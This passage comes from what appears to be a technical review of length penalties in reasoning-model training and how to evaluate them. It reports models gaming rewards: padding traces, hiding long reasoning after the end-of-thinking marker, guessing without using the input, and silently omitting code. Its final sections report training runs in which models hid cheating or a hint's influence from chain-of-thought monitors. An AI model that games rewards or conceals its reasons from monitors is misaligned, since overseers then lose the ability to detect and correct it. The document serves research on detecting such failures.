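*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (An, Luo and Grauman, 2026) uses the correct answer instead. Its model answers questions about videos without writing out its reasoning. The model passes its internal representation of the question through the same middle layers up to two extra times. Stopping after r extra loops earns A − 0.001r, so another loop is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 0.1 percentage points. The stop head learns from the expected reward over all three exits, whose probabilities take the same form as in PonderNet.

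An and colleagues also trained the model to answer well at every exit, and this helped more than learning when to stop. With two loops on every question, this training raised average accuracy over six benchmarks from 63.5% to 64.1%. Learned stopping then reached 64.2%. The model already scored 63.9% with no extra loops, so the choice of exit could make little difference to accuracy.

### What finer credit requires

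A whole-trace reward needs only the final score and the length. The alternatives all need more.

| Method | What training needs in addition |
|---|---|
| Halt vector | Forced answers along each trace, the correct answer and access to the model's activations |
| S-GRPO | A graded answer at every cut |
| DASH | Intermediate answers that the model states and a program can check |
| SWAP | The probability of a known correct answer after every step |
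| Conciseness score | A separate model trained to judge traces |
| StreamStop | An action at every checkpoint and a reference action |
| Looped video model | A graded answer at every exit |

Most of these methods are practical because the answers are short. If the answer is an 800-token essay, writing one at each of 25 points in a trace takes 20,000 tokens per rollout, and a judge must score all 25. The judge's errors could easily exceed the difference in quality between neighbouring points. A conciseness score avoids this extra work because it requires only one reading of the trace, but Wang, Li and colleagues tested theirs only where a program could check the final answer.

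## Signs of premature stopping and gaming, and the tests that reveal them

A length reward can look successful in training while the model guesses, leaves out required work or moves its reasoning somewhere the reward doesn't count. Average accuracy and average length may not reveal any of these failures.

### Gaming, a bad price and failed training

The average reward helps distinguish a length penalty that is too high from collapse, and it can also reveal gaming. Developers can check for gaming by recalculating the average reward for the model before and after training, counting every token the model wrote and measuring quality with a test that training did not use.

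| Reward during training | Recalculated reward | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose | Fell or stayed level | Gaming | Correct the count or the quality measure |
| Rose | Rose, but accuracy is too low for users | Price too high | Lower the penalty coefficient |
| Fell | Fell | Training failure, such as collapse | Change the training method or go back to an earlier checkpoint |

Lowering the weight on the length penalty would have fixed Xie and colleagues' Llama-3.2-1B run, where the length count was accurate. When the count is wrong, a lower weight only weakens the incentive to game it.

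### Guessing without using the input

The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, describes a model that reads a shopper's recent clicks, searches and purchases, reasons briefly and predicts the shopper's next search. Many predictions can be reasonable, so quality is a graded score that combines how well the prediction matches the actual search, how well the shopper's behaviour supports it, and a judge model's assessment.

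A short reasoning trace can mean that the shopper's intention was obvious, or that the model guessed a popular search without using the shopper's history. A flat length penalty rewards both equally.

| Training | Quality | Invalid outputs | Responses with reasoning | Median reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 65.5% | 8.5% | 92.0% | 52 |
| Quality only | 73.2% | 3.6% | 97.0% | 62 |
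| Flat length penalty | 64.8% | 10.5% | 0.2% | 0 |
| Quality gate and fixed budget | 74.0% | 3.0% | 97.4% | 42 |
| The same, with a budget for each input | 75.2% | 2.7% | 97.0% | 24 |
| The same, with an adaptive coefficient | 75.7% | 2.6% | 97.6% | 20 |
| The same, with a multiplicative penalty | 78.6% | 1.6% | 98.5% | 14 |

Under the flat penalty, the model wrote fluent searches that didn't fit the shopper. The overall quality score understates this damage, since 64.8% is only just below the baseline, but the judge's separate scores make it clear. Grounding in the shopper's behaviour fell from 0.628 at baseline to 0.388 and logic from 0.620 to 0.398, while expression rose from 0.706 to 0.806.

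This is indirect evidence of guessing. A developer could test for guessing directly by giving the model another shopper's history and checking whether its prediction changes. The team ran a similar test on the reasoning. At one stage of the flat-penalty run, the model wrote a single token before its answer. Deleting that token lowered quality by 11.1 percentage points, but replacing it with a shuffled one changed quality by only 0.2 points. The model needed some token there to move on to its answer, but the token carried almost no information about the shopper.

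The length penalty alone probably doesn't explain the final result. Earlier in the run, quality was 72.8% with a median of 6 tokens. Removing those 6 tokens and losing 8 points of quality raises the reward only if the penalty is more than about 0.013 per token. At that rate, the baseline's 52 tokens would incur a penalty of 0.69, which is more than its quality score. This estimate is rough because it uses medians, but a training failure seems a more likely cause.

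The repair starts with a quality gate. An answer qualifies if its quality score passes a threshold and it breaks none of the fixed rules, such as giving exactly one search. Length affects the reward only when at least two answers to the same input qualify and their lengths differ. Even then, tokens within a budget B cost nothing. In the final version, a qualifying answer with quality Q and length L earns

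reward = Q × exp(−λC), where C = (L − B)/B for answers over the budget and 0 otherwise

Suppose a well-grounded search scores 0.8 after 30 tokens of reasoning and a guess scores 0.5 after none. A flat penalty of 0.01 per token gives both a reward of 0.5. With a budget of 20 tokens and λ = 0.2, the multiplicative formula gives the search 0.72 and the guess 0.5. A further check switches off the length term for any group in which that term would rank a clearly worse answer above a better one.

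The team calls the gate the essential safeguard, but introduced it in the same run as the one-sided budget, so either could have restored the reasoning. The evaluator that produced the training reward also scored the final comparison, so some of the rise to 78.6% may reflect a better fit to that evaluator. To limit this risk, the team hid the length of the reasoning from the evaluator and tested the evaluator with popular but irrelevant searches and with brands that the shopper's history didn't support.

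### Skipping the reasoning, or stopping at the first rewarded length

By the end of the flat-penalty run, almost every response contained only an answer. A reward can push a model in this direction even without an explicit length penalty. In *LenGuard-GPC*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about several photographs of the same scene. For each token, they measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without a one-sentence hint in the prompt, then subtracted 0.005 times the total from the reward. Each extra token adds to the total, so a longer response tends to lose more reward even when its reasoning is sound.

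Tao and colleagues warn that this could lead to bare answers. They also warn against the obvious remedy, a fixed bonus for every response above a minimum length, because responses could gather just above the minimum. Their own bonus has stages:

- below 160 tokens, it is 0;
- from 160 to 360 tokens, it rises from 0.25 to 0.30;
- from there to 768 tokens, it stays at 0.30;
- beyond 768 tokens, it is 0.

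This only partly removes the incentive to stop at 160 tokens. Each token between 160 and 360 adds 0.00025 to the bonus, which outweighs the penalty only if the divergence at that token is below 0.05. Where the divergence is higher, stopping at 160 still earns most of the bonus with the least penalty. Reaching 160 also adds five times as much to the bonus as going from 160 to 360. A bonus that rose gradually from zero would avoid the jump at 160.

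On MMSI-Bench, a test of reasoning across several images, accuracy was 32.2% with ordinary GRPO, 33.5% with the divergence penalty alone and 36.1% with the staged bonus added. The bonus seems useful, but Tao and colleagues did not compare it with a fixed bonus or report how lengths were distributed. On ViewSpatial, another benchmark they used, the average response shrank from 196.5 tokens to 121.6, below the length where the bonus begins. Accuracy still rose from 44.4% to 46.9%, so these short responses were not necessarily premature. Tao and colleagues attribute them to easier questions about single images.

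Average length can't reveal premature stopping or gaming, so a developer should track the share of responses with no reasoning and plot the distribution of lengths to look for a spike wherever the reward changes abruptly.

### Cheaper ways of doing the task

A length penalty can also change which method the model tries. Researchers trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics for 100 steps with Arora and Zanette's penalty at α = 0.4. They then gave both the original and the trained model a text of about 2,500 tokens with one misspelled word, "independant", and asked how many spelling errors it had. The original model answered correctly in 94% of attempts and the trained model in 84%.

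The original model checked the text word by word. In half of its wrong attempts, the trained model considered whole paragraphs at a time and reported no errors. It adopted this plan at the start of the trace, so the penalty had changed its approach rather than cut word-by-word checking short. When the prompt asked for step-by-step work, the model went back to checking each word, which showed that it could still do the task properly but no longer did so by default.

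With 100 attempts per model, the ten-point gap is about 2.3 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But every attempt used the same text, and the comparison did not include a model trained without the length penalty.

A test of code editing did include that control. The task was to move one method out of a class into a separate function and return the complete code. The penalized model had trained for another 60 steps at α = 0.6. On two tasks its accuracy dropped sharply. It wrote the new function correctly, but often stopped copying the rest of the class around where the method had been, which left out all the later methods.

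None of the missing methods needed changes. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later method did need editing, the model's performance recovered fully. The model had been skipping the copying rather than the difficult part, but a user who replaced the original file with its output would still have lost working code. Nothing in the reasoning traces indicated the omission.

The penalty in these experiments applied to the length of both the reasoning trace and the answer. This prevents a model from avoiding the penalty by moving its reasoning into the answer, but it also penalizes output the user needs. The training questions were mathematics problems with short final answers, so the model never lost reward for leaving out part of a long answer. Adding tasks whose checker rejects incomplete output would probably discourage such omissions.

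### Padding

A plain length penalty doesn't reward padding, but a target length, a minimum length, or a reward for longer reasoning on hard questions does. *Chart-RVR* (2025) documents padding in a model trained to answer questions about charts. The reward favoured longer traces, and the model sometimes lengthened them with line breaks or repeated text. The padding usually began early in training and could end in a collapse from which the model never recovered.

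To fix this, the developers gave half of the length reward starting at 100 tokens and the full reward only above a higher threshold, so that traces would grow gradually. They also gave no reward to responses with more than five line breaks in a row. That rule catches only one kind of filler. A more general check is to compress traces with an ordinary file-compression program, since repetitive text compresses much more than varied text.

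*What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a guide to practical failures in reinforcement learning, attributes this kind of repetition to a shaped reward combined with too weak a penalty for drifting from the original model. It recommends a drift penalty coefficient of at least 0.005 and a penalty on repetition. Capping the reward for length also helps. The Alibaba team's one-sided budget removes the incentive altogether, because a response gets no extra reward for using up the budget.

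The same guide suggests watching for a median length that keeps rising after accuracy has levelled off, and for a rise in tokens per right answer. The second measure can mislead because it improves when a model gives up. A model with 90% accuracy and 3,000 tokens per question uses 3,333 tokens per right answer. If it falls to 60% accuracy and 1,000 tokens per question, the figure halves to 1,667.

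### Moving reasoning into text that doesn't count

Hybrid reasoning models can either reason first or answer directly. AutoThink, a method for training them, gives a reward of 1 for a right answer after reasoning and 0 for a wrong one. A direct answer earns 2 if right and −1 if wrong. AutoThink treats a response as direct if it begins with the end-of-thinking marker, whatever the model writes afterwards.

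*Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that models exploit this definition. On AIME 2024, the "direct" responses of a model from AutoThink's first training stage averaged 10,845 tokens, almost as many as the 11,976 in its ordinary reasoning responses. In one example, the model closed its reasoning section immediately, wrote a long derivation with words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and then closed the section again.

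Long reasoning that is right with probability p earns an average reward of p in the usual place. After the marker, the same reasoning earns 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, which is higher whenever p is above one half. At 90% accuracy, the model would earn 1.7 instead of 0.9. Overall length did not reveal this, because the average response on AIME still fell from 16,865 tokens to 11,701. A developer can detect the problem only by measuring length separately for each mode or searching direct answers for words typical of reasoning.

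Gan and colleagues' fix caps the length of direct responses separately for each question, at twice the average length of the final answers that followed the model's reasoning on that question, or at 1,000 tokens if the group contains no such answers. A direct response over the cap gets a reward of −2 even if it is right. After training with this rule, direct responses on AIME 2024 averaged 995 tokens, compared with 4,076 for AdaptThink at its default setting, which applies the same cap to every question.

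The repaired model answered only 1.7% of AIME 2024 questions directly, so direct answers explain few of the tokens saved there. Across five mathematics benchmarks, its accuracy rose from 37.0% to 41.0% and its average length fell from 12,736 tokens to 5,893. Most of this reduction came from shorter reasoning responses, even though the reward for those responses had no length term. The 16,000-token limit in training may have caused part of the reduction. The rule may also leave a loophole, because longer final answers after reasoning would raise the cap.

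Reasoning can also move from the trace into the answer without any incentive from training. When Ehab and colleagues' controller stopped traces on AIME, the reasoning model continued reasoning in its answer. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that six models often wrote visible reasoning before their answers even with their thinking mode switched off. They did so least on yes-or-no questions and most on open-ended ones. A developer should therefore measure reasoning outside the trace both before and after training.

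Agents produce a lot of text outside the reasoning trace. In *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), tool calls made up 51–64% of a Qwen reasoning model's output in four of five workloads. This is normal behaviour for an agent, but a penalty on thinking tokens alone would cover less than half of the output in such workloads.

### Comparing accuracy at the same length

Once all tokens are counted, a developer can plot accuracy against tokens for the old and new systems over a range of budgets or penalty coefficients. Comparing single points can mislead, because the new system may only have moved along the old system's curve.

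A method for shortening reasoning should at least beat a random mix of full reasoning on some questions and none on the rest. This mix can reach any average length between the two without training. Xia and colleagues report that ACTS beat it in nearly all of their tests. The table shows the comparison on two benchmarks, using the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoner.

| | MATH-500 | AMC |
|---|---|---|
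| No reasoning | 78.8%, 730 tokens | 54.5%, 1,600 tokens |
| Full reasoning | 92.6%, 4,339 | 83.1%, 7,863 |
| ACTS | 85.2%, 1,866 | 79.8%, 4,486 |
| Random mix with the same length as ACTS | 83.1%, 1,866 | 67.7%, 4,486 |

On AMC, the controller does far better than the mix. On MATH-500, it leads by about two points, which is within the margin of error for 500 questions, so skipping the reasoning on a random 69% of them would have worked almost as well.

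A full curve can also show where extra tokens start to lower accuracy. With the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoner, ACTS lost some accuracy on AIME and GPQA Diamond at the largest budgets. Xia and colleagues found that the controller prompted the reasoner to try new approaches more often, in 42% of its actions on GPQA Diamond, up from 25%, and that the small reasoner could not complete them.

### Splitting the results by difficulty

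Average accuracy can barely change while accuracy on hard questions falls. Under ACOER, the adaptive reward of Lee and colleagues, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 88.8% to 88.4%, but on the hardest of the five levels it fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. The following table converts the reported percentages into numbers of questions.

| Level | Questions | Right before training | Right after training | Tokens before | Tokens after |
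|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 42 | 42 | 2,814 | 603 |
| 2 | 90 | 86 | 87 | 3,266 | 845 |
| 3 | 105 | 96 | 97 | 4,374 | 1,580 |
| 4 | 128 | 115 | 116 | 6,062 | 2,071 |
| 5 | 134 | 105 | 100 | 8,404 | 3,986 |

The drop on level 5 is a net loss of five questions, which is weak evidence. If the model lost exactly five and gained none, and each change was equally likely to be a loss or a gain, all five would go the same way one time in 16. If it lost more than five but gained others, for the same net loss, the result would be even less surprising.

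The drop doesn't appear on larger tests. On MATH-Hard, which has 1,324 difficult problems from the same collection, accuracy under ACOER rose from 76.4% to 78.1%. The damage from the fixed correct-only bonus was much clearer, since even the run that survived lost far more accuracy on OlympiadBench than on MATH-500.

If questions have no difficulty labels, a developer can sort them by how much reasoning should help. The Alibaba team used a separate language model to identify which inputs needed reasoning. Supplying a full written rationale improved a measure of overlap with the shopper's actual search by 0.085 on those inputs and by 0.023 on the others. Premature stopping would probably do most of its harm on the inputs identified as needing reasoning.

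### Sorting questions by who was right

Xia and colleagues group questions by whether the reasoner answered correctly on its own and whether it did so with ACTS. This helps distinguish useful cuts in reasoning from harmful ones.

| Class | Reasoner alone | With ACTS | What a shorter trace suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorten | Right | Right | ACTS removed unnecessary reasoning |
| Rescue | Wrong | Right | ACTS avoided a long mistake |
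| Regress | Right | Wrong | ACTS may have stopped too early or misdirected the reasoner |
| Both wrong | Wrong | Wrong | ACTS spent less on a question that neither system solved |

With the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoner, rescued questions accounted for 28% of the tokens saved. With Qwen3-8B, where rescues were rare, 42% of the savings came from questions that both systems got right. Regressions accounted for less than 5% with either model. Xia and colleagues take this as evidence that the controller doesn't simply cut traces short.

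Shares of tokens are a poor measure of harm, however. The analysis used the smallest budget at which ACTS matched the reasoner's accuracy. When two systems have equal accuracy, the number of regressions must equal the number of rescues, however few tokens the regressions save. A developer should therefore count the questions in each class as well as the tokens. With Qwen3-8B, most of the remaining savings must come from questions that both systems got wrong. Stopping early on those questions didn't lower accuracy in the test, but it could still reflect a tendency to stop too soon, which would lower accuracy on slightly easier questions.

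Questions also move between classes by chance. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a question, two runs of the same model will produce a regression a quarter of the time and a rescue just as often. Comparing two runs of the old system shows how often each happens without any real change.

### New tasks, longer training and repeated runs

The spelling and code-editing failures appeared on tasks unlike the mathematics used in training. Accuracy on AIME 2025 held up throughout, so a mathematics test would not have revealed them. It is useful to add tasks that need exhaustive checking and tasks that require long outputs, because the length penalty encourages shortcuts on both. Tests on ordinary requests may reveal little. On 100 real chat requests, a judge model found no clear difference in false statements, confusion, tone or amount of information between Qwen3-4B trained with the penalty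 and without it. But on 2,500 requests related to fraud and deception, three penalized models gave more curt refusals and fewer refusals with explanations.

Systems with a separate controller also need tests on reasoners that weren't used to train the controller. When Xia and colleagues applied ACTS to a Llama-based model from NVIDIA, accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks stayed within 2.5 points of the original. But ACTS saved only 18–20% of tokens, about half as much as with the reasoner used in training.

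Training past the first good checkpoint shows whether a reward is stable. With the Alibaba team's flat penalty, quality peaked at 72.8% and ended at 64.8%. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, GRPO-LEAD matched the original model's 88.8% on MATH-500 after 200 steps, then fell to 55.8% by step 1,200. An early checkpoint may still be good enough to use if it passes the other tests, but it doesn't show that the reward will work again with a different model, dataset or training length.

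To judge whether a reward causes collapse, a developer also needs several runs with different random seeds. The fixed correct-only bonus caused collapse in one of Lee and colleagues' two runs. If a reward causes collapse half the time, a single run will look safe half the time. At the 95% confidence level, three runs without a collapse rule out only collapse rates above 63%. Ten such runs lower that limit to 26%.

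### How many questions a test needs

Each of the 30 questions in one year's AIME is worth 3.3 percentage points. For a model that solves half of them, the standard error from the choice of questions can be as large as 9 points. Sampling each question many times gives a better estimate of the model's success on those 30, but it doesn't reduce the error in generalizing to other questions of the same kind.

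When two models answer the same questions once each, only the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong help show which model is better. By the reasoning used for the level-5 results, the smallest difference that is statistically significant at the usual 5% level is six such questions, all favoring the same model. Six questions amount to 20 points on AIME and 1.2 points on MATH-500.

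The number of questions needed to detect a difference d four times out of five is roughly

n = 7.8 × D / d²

where D is the share of questions that exactly one of the models answers correctly.

| True difference | Disagreement on 5% of questions | On 10% | On 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3,900 | 7,800 | 15,700 |
| 2 points | 980 | 2,000 | 3,900 |
| 5 points | 160 | 310 | 630 |

Lee and colleagues estimate that detecting a difference of one or two points takes about 2,000 questions. That number is about right for a two-point difference between models that disagree on a tenth of the questions, but a one-point difference needs four times as many.

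Developers of length penalties usually want to show that accuracy has not fallen, but a statistically insignificant difference doesn't prove this. They need to choose the largest acceptable loss in advance and check that the confidence interval rules out a larger one. ACOER's accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 0.4 points. If exactly one of the two models was correct on 40 of the 500 questions, the 95% interval would run from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 2.1. That would be enough evidence to use the length-penalized model if a three-point loss were acceptable, but a one-point limit would require a larger test.

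## What length pressure does to the honesty of written reasoning

Accuracy tests check whether a shorter trace still leads to a right answer, but developers also read traces, or have another model read them, to catch a system that is cheating on a task or telling users what they want to hear. This works only if the trace contains the considerations that decided the answer. A per-token penalty favors dropping any sentence that doesn't help the model earn the quality reward, including admissions such as "I'm choosing this because the user prefers it."

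Much of the text that a length penalty removes is of no use to a monitor. When Arora and Zanette asked the original 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to add 1 and 1, it wrote more than a page, including digressions on Boolean algebra and the Peano axioms. After training with their penalty at α = 0.4, it wrote three sentences. But such training may also remove the few sentences that a monitor needs.

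Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects what determined the answer, and monitorable if someone who sees only the trace can detect a particular kind of behaviour. A trace can lack either property without any intent to deceive.

### The hint test

Nobody can observe directly what determined a model's answer, so researchers plant a cause and check whether the trace admits it.

1. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer, say B.
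2. They ask it again with a hint that points to another option, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D.
3. They keep only the questions on which the model switches to D.
4. They read the traces for those questions and count one as faithful if it admits that the hint changed the answer.

The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers whose traces pass. Even an honest model can score below 100%, because some switches happen by chance. Suppose the model switches on 200 questions, and on 30 of them it would have picked D on a second attempt without any hint. An honest model would not cite the hint as its reason on those 30, so its rate could be at most 85%. This maximum is lower for models whose answers are less consistent.

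### Opposite results on the same models

Arora and Zanette applied the test to their own models and found that faithfulness fell under the length penalty. They counted a trace as faithful if it contained words such as "Stanford" and "professor".

A later study by the group that ran the previous section's spelling and code-editing tests found the opposite. It used 5,000 questions from MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, with several kinds of hint. Faithfulness rose with the strength of the penalty in the models Arora and Zanette had trained, and in Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B, which the group trained with the same correct-only reward. The more a model's traces had shrunk on MATH-500, the more faithful they were on the hinted questions, and the relationship was roughly linear.

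The two teams counted different things. The later team had a language model judge whether the trace used the hint as a reason for the answer. If a model writes that the professor favours D, writes that it will work independently and then answers D, its trace passes a keyword search but fails this test. An invented example shows how one model can produce both results.

| Out of 100 switched answers | Before training | After training |
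|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions the hint | 80 | 60 |
| Trace gives the hint as a reason | 30 | 45 |

By the keyword measure, faithfulness fell from 80% to 60%. By the stricter measure, it rose from 30% to 45%.

The rates also varied considerably depending on whether the hint was at the start, middle or end of the prompt. The later team mostly put it in the middle, where it changed the most answers. To reproduce Arora and Zanette's figures, the team had to count mentions and try other positions. The results then agreed within the 95% confidence interval for all but one model, so the original finding was probably not a mistake.

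The stricter measure is better for oversight, since a trace that dismisses a hint and then follows it misleads its reader. But "The professor says D, so D" is about the shortest route to an answer, and a model that learned to take it would score as more faithful while becoming easier to mislead. The same training did make Qwen3-4B more inclined to take shortcuts. Developers should therefore report how many answers the hint changed alongside the faithfulness rate.

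The later team also asked each model afterwards whether the hint had been a significant input. It worded the question two ways, with "yes" as the admission in one and "no" in the other, so that a habit of agreeing could not produce the result. When the original trace had mentioned the hint, the penalized model was more likely to admit using it. This was still true when the penalized model read the original model's trace instead of its own, so differences between the traces did not fully explain the change.

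### How much of the rise comes from shorter traces

If the original model's short traces were already more faithful than its long ones, training could have raised the faithfulness rate just by making short traces more common. To test this, the researchers sorted the traces by length and calculated what the rate would be if only the mix of lengths had changed. Here is the calculation with invented numbers.

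| | Short traces | Long traces | Faithfulness rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model: share that is faithful | 50% | 30% | |
| Original model: mix of lengths | 20% | 80% | 34% |
| Same model with the new mix of lengths | 80% | 20% | 46% |
| Trained model as measured | 80% | 20% | 63% |

The rate rises by 29 points, and the new mix of lengths accounts for 12 of them. It doesn't explain the other 17 points, or 59% of the rise. In the real data for Qwen3-4B under the strongest penalty, the unexplained share was also about 59%. Shorter traces may account for the remaining 41%, but the calculation doesn't prove that they do.

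The researchers have no explanation for the rest. They looked for a pattern in the model's activations that corresponded to faithfulness, but they did not rely on the one they found because they could use it only to push the model towards admitting the hint, not away from it. They also counted how often the model wrote "wait". Among traces of equal length, those with more of these reversals were more often faithful. The penalty made reversals rarer in the mathematics training but more common in short traces on the hinted questions, so the counts did not settle the question.

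As traces got shorter, faithfulness rose and then fell, peaking in about the same range of lengths for every version of Qwen3-4B. The most compressed version kept about 15% of the original output tokens. An even stronger penalty could make most traces shorter than the peak range and reverse the gain in faithfulness.

The two studies show how habits learned on honest work carry over to hinted questions. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and both rewards applied the length penalty only to right answers in mathematics, where a correct derivation is usually the reason for the answer. Nothing in training rewarded the models for concealing a motive or a shortcut. Neither study therefore shows what a length penalty would do in a training run where the model earns reward by cheating and a monitor reads its trace.

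### Three kinds of length pressure

*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared three of the rewards described earlier: ThinkPrune's hard limit, L1's target length in the prompt and Kimi k1.5's comparison within the group. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B on 2,223 competition mathematics problems. They tested L1 at targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, which made five settings per model and 15 in all.

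Their measure of faithfulness is how far the trace helps someone predict what the model will do next. Three other language models see a case, such as a patient's clinical measurements, along with the reasoner's answer. They then predict its answer for a similar patient, first without the trace and then with it. The score is

(accuracy with the trace − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

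If the trace raises the accuracy of the predictions from 70% to 80%, it removes a third of the errors, so the score is 33%.

Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. The table gives three examples.

| Model and reward | Reduction in trace length | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B, L1 | About 70% | 38.4% | About 21% |
| Qwen3-4B, Kimi k1.5 | 75% | 32.7% | 23.0% |
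| Qwen3-8B, Kimi k1.5 | 65% | 29.8% | 33.1% |

ThinkPrune shortened traces by 42% on Qwen3-8B and 29% on Olmo3-7B without lowering the score, so trace length alone is a poor measure of how much length pressure has harmed the honesty of the reasoning.

Most of the loss in faithfulness came from inconsistent answers. Lewis-Lim and colleagues asked each question ten times and found that the trained models often contradicted themselves more. A reasoning trace can't help anyone predict an answer that changes from one attempt to the next. Across the 15 settings, the change in faithfulness correlated more strongly with the change in consistency (0.87) than with the change in length (0.46).

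One task was to predict diabetes from patient records. The original Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient with glucose in the diabetic range and no diabetes for 99% of the others, and its traces described glucose as the deciding factor. After L1 training, with a target of 1,000 tokens, it predicted diabetes in 91% of attempts for patients with diabetic glucose, about half for those with prediabetic glucose and a quarter for those with normal glucose. Its traces still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor. The faithfulness score on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

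This model's answers became erratic and its stated reason became unreliable, but as far as anyone can tell, it concealed nothing. The difference between erratic answers and concealment matters for the remedy, because a developer can detect erratic answers by repeating questions, without reading any traces.

Training did make the traces more misleading when the second patient's details changed the model's answer. In these cases, the original models' traces already lowered the predictors' accuracy by 2 to 3 points, and training lowered it by another 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 settings.

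### What a monitor can still catch

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also planted influences and had a separate model, the monitor, look for them in the trace. The monitor's score ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if the monitor catches real influence with few false alarms.

In one test, the reasoner gave advice after seeing information about the user's opinions. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original model, although some traces were 70% shorter. Even the shortest traces usually summarized the user's views first and then related the answer to them.

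The other test added a sentence to each of 150 medical questions, saying for example that most colleagues favoured a particular wrong answer. Scores fell by 0.1 or less in most settings, but with L1's 512-token target they fell by more than 0.2 for all three models, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

The traces hid the planted sentence's influence in two ways. With Qwen3-8B, the monitor judged that the trace had ignored the sentence in 40% of the responses that gave the suggested answer, up from 6%. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the sentence but presented it as agreeing with a clinical argument, in 37% of such responses, up from 11%. A keyword search would count those traces as acknowledging the sentence, although they hide its influence as effectively as traces that never mention it.

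The opposite happened to Qwen3-4B under Arora and Zanette's penalty, where traces became more likely to give the hint as a reason. The amount of shortening probably doesn't fully explain the difference, since that penalty cut the model's output by up to 85% on mathematics. The questions, the hints and the kind of length pressure also differed. L1 puts a token target in the prompt, so the model works to a limit while it answers the medical question. A correct-only penalty acts during training and leaves the model free to write more when it needs to.

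Another experiment with target lengths points to the same conclusion. NeuronFeed's *Length penalties in AI reasoning models reduce transparency without stopping bias* reports that compressed versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B mentioned misleading hints 7 to 35 percentage points less often, while the hints influenced their answers nearly as much as before. Mentions are the weaker measure, but ignoring the hints can't explain the drop.

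Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that the drop in the monitor's score on the medical questions depended more on how far training had compressed a model's traces than on their final length (correlation 0.68 with compression). Under the 512-token target, Olmo3-7B wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B did after ThinkPrune, but the monitor scored 0.49 on Olmo3-7B's traces and 0.83 on Qwen3-8B's. A minimum trace length would therefore be a poor safeguard. Comparing the monitor's score before and after training, at the same token target users will get, makes more sense.

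### Charging for length and charging for content

A length penalty subtracts the same amount for every token, regardless of its meaning. At 0.05 per thousand tokens, a 20-token admission lowers the reward by 0.001. GRPO can magnify this effect because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of right answers whose lengths have a standard deviation of 100 tokens, the admission lowers the advantage by 0.2. But any other sentence of the same length lowers it equally, so the model gains nothing by cutting the admission instead of a redundant check.

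Lewis-Lim and colleagues place length pressure between training on outcomes alone and penalizing the content of the reasoning. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that training on outcomes alone improved faithfulness at first and then had no further effect. A penalty on content specifically targets admissions. When Bowen Baker and colleagues penalized traces that revealed cheating, their models learned to hide the intent and kept cheating.

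Google has since measured a similar effect in a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. The run was not used for any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage about the run from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with cheating became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

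| For every 100 shortcuts at the start | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

Cheating increased during the run, and silent cheating roughly quadrupled, but a developer who judged by the wording of the traces would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the training process, the wording stayed about the same. This is good evidence that the direct pressure caused the change in wording, although it comes from a single pair of runs.

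The evidence against length penalties is weaker. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite two earlier experiments, each with one penalty. MacDermott and colleagues (2025) penalized the number of words and found no consistent effect on monitorability, but their models learned to reason in Chinese. This lowered the word count, possibly because Chinese doesn't put spaces between words. A monitor that reads only English couldn't have read those traces. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) predicted that length penalties would make traces harder to monitor, and confirmed it on toy tasks by penalizing reasoning above a fixed length.

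Some of the finer-grained methods described earlier fall between the two kinds of pressure. SWAP gives the largest share of its penalty to the steps that do least to raise the probability of the correct answer. A step admitting that a hint decided the answer does nothing to raise that probability, so it would be among the most heavily penalized. A learned conciseness score has a similar weakness, because the judge might mark the same admission as irrelevant. Neither method penalizes every token equally, so a developer who uses either has more reason to run the hint test than one who penalizes only the token count.
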